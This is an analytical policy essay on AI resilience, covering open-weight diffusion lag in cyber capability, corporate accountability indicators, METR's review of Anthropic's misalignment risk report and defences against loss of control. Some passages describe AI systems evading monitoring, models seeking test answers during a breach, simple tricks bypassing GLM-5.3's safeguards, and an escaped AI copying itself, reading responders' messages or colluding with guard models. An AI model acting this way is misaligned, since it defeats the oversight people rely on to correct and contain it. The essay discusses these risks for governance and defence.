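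The accord could also hinder cooperation. When another government asks for more, a company can reply that it already has an auditor. If the American standards differ from the EU's code of practice, companies will have to prepare two sets of documents and will probably ask Europe to accept the easier set.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed their own voluntary commitments to set up safety teams and test their models. Researchers could compare these commitments with the American standards line by line, but only if the six companies publish the standards they are due to have by the end of January. Publication would have few drawbacks for them, and it would let companies in other countries adopt the same standards without joining an American agreement.

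### Scoring a company's contribution to resilience

Governments and customers could more easily reward companies for helping others if they could measure that help. In August 2026, Simons and colleagues adapted the framework that Gandhi and colleagues had designed for countries, producing 16 indicators for companies that sell or deploy AI agents. They tried the indicators on Microsoft, using 21 of its public documents.

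| Part of the framework | What the indicators cover | What Microsoft's documents showed |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | How widely companies use the agents, what agents may do without approval, whether marketing presents them as people, limits on use | Ambitious plans for "digital workers"; many high-risk uses lead to an internal review instead of a ban |
| Coping | Stopping an agent, keeping logs, human review, repairing harm | Strong logging; no promise of an emergency shutdown or of compensation for victims |
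| Adaptive | Agent identities, incident reports, rewards for finding flaws, risk thresholds, tests by the company and by outsiders | Strong on identities and testing; thin and inconsistent on incidents |
| Transformative | Defensive AI tools for others, tools that let customers control their agents | Well covered, though the lasting effect is uncertain |

Microsoft did best where it can also sell resilience, as with security software, and worst where a promise would cost money or limit its choices. For example, its framework for severe risks has a "critical" level that includes fully automating AI research. A model at that level would trigger further review and extra safeguards, but Microsoft doesn't rule out deploying it.

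The researchers searched for 306 keywords, read the matches and kept 142 excerpts. The number of excerpts on a topic was a poor measure of quality. Risk thresholds had the most, with 25, yet firm limits were among the weakest areas. Another 15 concerned "remediation", but Microsoft mostly used the word to mean fixing computers rather than compensating people harmed by an agent.

The results are also inconsistent in places. According to the discussion, Microsoft's documents don't cover rapid intervention, but the detailed table lists a tool that detects and stops risky actions by agents. Nobody has yet tested whether a second team would reach the same conclusions from the same documents, or shown that companies with better results cause fewer incidents.

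Simons and colleagues don't score Microsoft, and they warn against reading their case study as a score. They chose Microsoft partly because it publishes so much, so a company that publishes less would probably show more gaps even if it behaved equally well. A ranking based on these indicators could reward companies for writing documents. It could also go out of date quickly. In December, Microsoft recommended an external way to shut down the most consequential AI systems, which is close to a commitment the researchers couldn't find in its earlier documents.

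The framework would be more useful if the indicators required evidence of results. A buyer could ask how many minutes a company took to stop an agent in its last exercise, or how many victims it notified within a day. Companies would have to let someone check the answers.

### What METR saw that the public couldn't

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how much difference access can make. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing unintended goals was low. METR examined the claim with access to material that Anthropic had left out of the public report.

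METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. But it thought this was mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to pose a greater risk, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If METR is right, the risk could grow as the models improve, even if Anthropic's safeguards don't get worse.

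The withheld examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who scored the company from its public documents, as Simons and colleagues did with Microsoft, would have rated its monitoring too highly. Companies sometimes have good reasons to withhold such examples, which can show an attacker or a future model how to avoid detection. But withholding them also lets a company decide which evidence the public can use to judge it.

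Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR publish an unfavourable review, which a company seeking only good publicity would have avoided. But the arrangement still depends on the company's consent, and METR can only publish its opinion. Amodei has compared outside monitoring to bank supervision, but *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects that bank regulators are effective because the government can impose serious penalties.

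The auditors that the six companies are hiring under the accord will have even less influence if they report only to the companies' boards. They could at least insist on contracts that give them access to the evidence the company withholds from the public and the right to say publicly when that evidence changes their conclusions.

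## How much frontier AI risk can resilience manage?

Resilience can manage much of the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks, because people can usually repair the damage. It can manage less of the risk from biological attacks, which may kill people before a treatment is available, and very little of the risk from an AI system that can outwit everyone trying to stop it. Disagreements about resilience are mostly about how long governments can keep a dangerous capability from spreading and which of these risks matters most.

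### Restrict AI or prepare for it?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prioritise resilience. They described AI as a "normal technology" in a 2025 essay and restated their case a year later in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They expect AI to change the economy slowly because companies need years to reorganise around new tools, but they accept that attackers don't have to wait for companies to do so.

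Kapoor and Narayanan distrust what they call extraordinary interventions. These restrict an activity before it has caused harm, burden people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypass the usual democratic procedures. A president who banned the release of a capable model by executive order might do all three. They also expect such bans to expand. Because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, a government that wanted to stop a capability from spreading would have to license new models, then restrict open-weight ones, and perhaps control where researchers may work. In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

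Kapoor and Narayanan accept milder measures, such as testing a model before release so that defenders have time to prepare. But they think open-weight models and ordinary paid access keep the public within a few months of the frontier. They argue that governments have neglected resilience because it requires Congress, many agencies and thousands of organisations to act, while a president can restrict a company alone. This weakens their case, because a restriction may be the only measure a government manages to take in time.

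In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner distinguishes rules about the most advanced models from rules about a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. She agrees with Bernardi and colleagues that falling costs make fixed-capability rules increasingly hard to enforce. She compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

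She therefore treats the diffusion lag as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments can lengthen this period by delaying the spread of a capability or by forecasting the capability earlier.

Toner was responding to a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive; and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief. They want to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model parameters and building safeguards into models. Anderljung and Hazell had argued earlier, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, that restricting access to some capabilities would become increasingly necessary.

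Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on deterrence against rival governments. They argue that a country that tried to dominate the world through AI should expect others to sabotage its project, with cyberattacks or even strikes on its data centres. This threat could restrain a government with large, visible data centres, but not a criminal with a downloaded model. Deterrence could also lead to war if one side misjudged the other's project.

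Others want to stop frontier development. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They proposed that nobody be allowed to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. That October, many AI scientists signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

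An AI treaty that some countries violate could still be worth having, provided that a few violations weren't enough to cause a disaster. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* objects that a treaty didn't stop the spread of nuclear weapons and wouldn't stop AI either. But President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and only nine have them today. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that a single violation could cause a disaster, so by their reasoning an AI treaty would have to be much stricter than the nuclear one.

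Some of the disagreement arises because people have different dangers in mind. Toner has found that many people who cite terrorists to defend nonproliferation are at least as worried about AI taking over, and expect to need the restrictions only for a short time. Her own case for adaptation covers misuse, and she says it doesn't extend to loss of control.

### How long is the buffer?

The buffer for a particular defence is the diffusion lag minus the time defenders need. If it is negative, attackers get the capability before defenders are ready.

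The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored 160 on Epoch's index of cyber ability (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). That put it between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Some of the scores behind the estimate rest on only a few tests.

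Epoch's figure is the gap on the day of the estimate. GLM-5.3 had come out in August, so attackers could download a model with roughly the abilities of the March and April models four or five months after those were released.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar lag in July. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the lag at four months on 70 separate hacking tasks and nearly seven months on simulated attacks against whole networks. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. The American institute, CAISI, likewise found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, performed comparably to a closed model released four months earlier. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the lag was broadly unchanged.

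For AI in general, the lag may be shorter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a May 2026 estimate of four months, and in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated a lag of 93 days on 3 December.

Defenders' speed is easier to measure. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations and found that the median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43 in a year, according to CyberScoop. The PHP repair took 55 days from the private advisory to the release, which is a rough guide for cases where defenders must also write the patch. The table takes three possible lags and subtracts each of these times, along with two from biology.

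| Defensive task | Days needed | Buffer if the lag is six months | If it is four months | If it is 93 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install an existing patch | 43 | 140 days | 79 days | 50 days |
| Write a patch as slowly as PHP's, then install it | 98 | 85 days | 24 days | −5 days |
| Bring the new American DNA screening policy fully into force | about 330 | −147 days | −208 days | −237 days |
| Fill a medical stockpile, assuming it takes two years | 730 | −547 days | −608 days | −637 days |

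A six-month lag is much longer than the median software repair time of 43 days, but half of repairs take longer than that median. The organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited, down from 38% a year earlier. Each day that defenders wait for access to the new model also takes a day from the time they have for repairs.

The biological rows are rougher because nobody has measured a biological lag as carefully. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the frontier on biology tasks and refused none of the risky ones it was given. The two-year figure for a stockpile is an assumption and may be optimistic. The United States handed out about 85 million respirators from its national stockpile during the 2009 influenza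 pandemic and hadn't replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived about ten years later.

If a stockpile takes two years to fill and the lag is six months, a government must order it 18 months before the first closed model has the dangerous ability. Toner wrote in the spring of 2025 that the ability to help novices make known pathogens was already clearly in sight. The American screening policy will take full effect about two and a half years later. AI forecasts are rarely precise enough to time orders for medicines, so governments would do best to start buying now the defences that take a long time to put in place, and to choose ones that are useful anyway, such as respirators and cleaner air.

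The lag depends on how many chips developers can get and whether they publish their best models. A government could lengthen it by persuading its own companies to publish later. But in June 2026 the Five Eyes cyber agencies told organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks, and Uren (2026) concluded in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep these abilities from criminals.

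Attacks also get cheaper over time. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, compared with $46 and $1.19 with two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. By the time a capability spreads, many more people may be able to afford to use it.

### Did the first buffer work?

Anthropic deliberately created a buffer when it limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the organisations with access found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. By September, when they wrote, GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own. In their tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but CAISI separately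 judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

People began to speak of "Black October" after the PHP emergency and a series of other serious flaws. These events led Lambert (2026) to reconsider his support for open models in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He took reports of overworked emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, because more people were helping to patch the internet.

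It is hard to say how much the head start helped. Finding 10,000 flaws protects nobody until people fix them, and Fasano and colleagues don't estimate how many attacks the repairs prevented. October might have been far worse without the repairs, but we have no comparison case to test this.

Evidence on other measures is thin too. The International AI Safety Report concluded in February 2026 that resilience measures were uneven and largely untested. The best results come from single tools, such as the repaired DNA screening software, tested under controlled conditions. Nobody has measured how much a country's combined defences reduce the harm from AI.

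### When defensive AI helps attackers

The offence-defence balance is the relative advantage that a technology gives to attackers or defenders. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used to think it unrealistic to remove every flaw that attackers could use, and aimed only to make attacks expensive. Its *The zero-days are numbered* argues that, with AI, defenders can now win "decisively".

The history of software security offers some support for relying on resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have for years found certain software flaws far faster than people can. Anyone could download these tools, yet they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders know their own systems better than attackers do. But the transition to an internet full of worms and viruses was rough, and for a time 15-year-olds could take major websites offline. Kapoor and Narayanan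 expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk during the transition to AI.

Defenders' use of AI can also make things worse, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. The same approach failed against Google's Chrome, and the paper makes no claim about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall. This work used to require rare expertise, but Anthropic says that frontier models have largely removed that obstacle. A company that uses AI to find a hundred flaws but takes weeks to deliver the published fixes to users may therefore give attackers time to exploit many of them.

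Reports of flaws can also arrive faster than people can deal with them. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, the median organisation faced about 50% more critical flaws than the year before, and some programmes that pay for such reports have closed because of the backlog. Suppose a hospital's staff can install 10 urgent patches a month, but 15 arrive. After half a year, 30 are waiting, even if staff could easily have installed any one of them in time.

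Defensive agents add a further risk because they need wide access to the systems they protect, and an attacker who takes one over gets the same access.

Whether attackers or defenders gain depends largely on who has to install the patch. Firefox updates itself, and both Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. A hospital may have to test a patch on old equipment first, or may have equipment whose maker no longer supplies patches. The same AI model can therefore favour the defenders of a browser and the attackers of a hospital. Until patching catches up with the discovery of flaws, spending on installing patches will probably protect more people than spending on finding more flaws.

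Patching can't stop every attack either, as Security Boulevard's *The Remediation Paradox* (2026) argues. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates that the first attack comes, on average, seven days before the patch is released, so organisations often have nothing to install when attacks begin. They need separate networks and backups against those attacks.

### Which harms can people repair?

The four functions of resilience fail under different conditions.

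| If the harm | Functions that still work | Functions that fail |
|---|---|---|
| is fast | Resisting; absorbing, if the defences act automatically; recovering afterwards | Adapting, if the next attack comes before people have learned from the last |
| is irreversible | Resisting; absorbing, which limits how many people suffer | Recovering |
| resists correction | Resisting; absorbing, in systems the adversary can't reach | Recovering, until someone removes the cause; adapting, if the adversary adapts faster |

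Cyberattacks are fast, but most of their damage is reversible. A hospital with offline backups can restore its records even if an AI agent encrypted them in minutes, as long as its network automatically cut off the infected machines. But the hospital can't undo the theft of medical records or the death of a patient because the ambulance had to go elsewhere. If attackers destroy large electrical transformers, utilities may wait a year or more for new ones. For these harms, resisting attacks and absorbing their effects matter more than recovering afterward.

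A biological attack unfolds over days or weeks, which gives doctors and laboratories some time to notice it, but the deaths it causes are irreversible. Screening helps resist an attack, and respirators and clean air help absorb it. Recovery has to wait for a vaccine. Adaptation helps only against the next outbreak, and a sufficiently bad pandemic would leave far fewer people alive to learn from it.

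Manipulation is often slow, and people can correct a false belief if they notice it. Correction is harder when there is a deadline, such as an election. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, someone released a fake recording of a party leader apparently discussing how to rig the vote. Slovak rules limited political coverage in those last days, which made the recording harder to rebut. His party lost, though nobody has shown that the recording changed the result.

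Countries can even recover from a manipulated election. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election because of a suspected covert online campaign, and Romanians voted again in May 2025. The annulment was a drastic remedy, and many Romanians thought it had damaged democracy more than the campaign had. Private manipulation is harder to detect, because a chatbot can mislead one person at a time in conversations that nobody else sees. Labels and fact-checkers don't help much if that person believes the chatbot.

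### Resilience against loss of control

The diffusion lag offers no protection against loss of control. A new model can escape while its developer is still testing it, when outsiders have nothing as capable to defend themselves with. According to a Lawfare analysis that discusses government licences for new models, rules about releases may miss some of the most serious future risks, because these could come from models that companies use internally. The prototype in the Hugging Face breach was an internal model of this kind.

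Ordinary security contained that breach. But the models were looking for test answers, and there is no sign that they tried to survive a shutdown. A system that had copied itself to other machines could return after every repair, because restoring a backup does little while the intruder is still inside the network. A system that could read the responders' messages could move before they acted.

Some measures would still work against an AI system that has escaped human control. It can't erase an offline backup over the internet or take over a water pump that has only manual controls, though it might trick or pay someone to help. Defenders would also be safer with AI tools from several developers. If the model that guards a network is a copy of the escaped one, it may share the same faults or even cooperate with it.

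Resilience is most useful against AI systems that are only as capable as a skilled human team. Hospitals and banks already defend themselves against such teams, and should often be able to cope with an AI system of similar ability. Against a system that outmatches every defender, the same measures would at best delay the harm. The delay would help only if somebody could use it, for example to switch off the data centres where the system was running.

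Even strong supporters of resilience accept that it has limits. Toner is much less hopeful about adapting to smarter-than-human machines than about adapting to misuse, because nobody has experience of adapting to such machines. Mengesha wants far more investment in emergency response but still thinks prevention is the better investment against existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its future.

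### Does resilience encourage companies to race?

Economists speak of moral hazard when someone takes more risk because others will bear part of the losses. Critics of resilience see this danger in AI, where companies may feel freer to release dangerous models if the public pays to protect hospitals from them.

Suppose a company would earn $100 million by releasing a model a month early, before its safeguards are ready. The early release would cause an expected $1.5 billion of damage to other people, and the company expects to pay for a tenth of it, or $150 million, so it waits. If a government then spends enough on resilience to halve the damage, the company's share falls to $75 million and it releases the model early. The public suffers an expected $750 million of damage that it would otherwise have avoided, and has also paid for the resilience.

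The result depends on how much of the damage the company has to pay for. If it pays nothing, it releases the model early in both cases, and resilience saves the public $750 million. If it pays a fifth, it waits in both cases. Moral hazard is a problem between these two levels, where companies pay enough to consider some of the damage but not all of it. Governments can respond by making companies pay more, rather than by leaving hospitals undefended.

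The public record doesn't show whether resilience has had this effect. AI companies were racing before anyone spent much money on AI resilience, and the fear of losing to a competitor is enough to explain the race. When OpenAI called for resilience and light regulation in 2025, it also asked the leading companies to share ways of reducing competitive pressure, and suggested that research might show whether the whole field should slow down as it approached AI that can improve itself. This is some evidence against the charge, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI would slow down when it mattered.

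The complaint about who pays is better founded. Kapoor and Narayanan count the absence of costs to AI companies as an advantage of resilience. This makes companies easier to win over, but it leaves hospitals, taxpayers and volunteer programmers to pay for risks the companies helped create.

AI developers could share the cost of resilience, as banks do with deposit insurance. Governments insure people's savings, but because this could tempt banks to gamble, they also charge banks for the insurance and limit the risks banks can take. Developers could likewise pay into a fund for emergency teams and software repairs, with higher payments for models with weaker safeguards. It would be hard to collect from a foreign company that gives its model away, and a high charge could push developers to countries that don't have one.

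### Could better defences make limits easier to agree?

Supporters of resilience reply that prevention will sometimes fail, however much companies spend on it. Mengesha doubts that even a 99% success rate would be enough. If safeguards have a 99% chance of stopping each attack and their failures are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred attacks gets through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

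Accidents may be just as hard to rule out. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), the RAND researcher Brian Jackson applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to AI. The theory holds that in a complicated system whose parts affect each other quickly, small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, so some accidents are inevitable however good the safety devices are. Power grids and banks are already systems of this kind, and AI agents make them faster and more connected. The accidents Jackson has in mind might cost billions of dollars but would fall well short of a global catastrophe. His argument is a good reason to prepare for accidents of that size, but it can't justify accepting even a small chance of one that nobody could recover from.

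Mengesha argues that governments that can't respond together have to rely increasingly on prevention, even where it can't remove the remaining risk. Better defences could also make limits on AI easier to agree on. A country that can survive a few treaty violations needs less certainty that nobody is cheating, so it can accept weaker inspections. This works for limits on models that help hackers, but not for limits on a system that might permanently escape human control, because a country might not survive even one violation.

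A limit is also easier to accept if people know when it will end. Governments could ask developers to withhold the weights of a strong hacking model until 90% of hospitals and water companies had installed the security patches that resulted from its use. They would also need to set a final release date, or a few slow hospitals could delay the model for years. This would combine Toner's buffer with the kind of short restriction that Kapoor and Narayanan are willing to consider.

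The idea that better defences make governments more willing to limit AI is still a theory, because no government has yet accepted a limit for that reason. Better defences could even make governments less willing. Mengesha notes that many researchers expect governments to adopt costly limits only after harmful incidents or near misses. If hospitals keep operating during repeated AI-assisted attacks, voters may conclude that the models aren't dangerous. Governments can reduce that risk by publishing what each attack would have done without the defences that stopped it.
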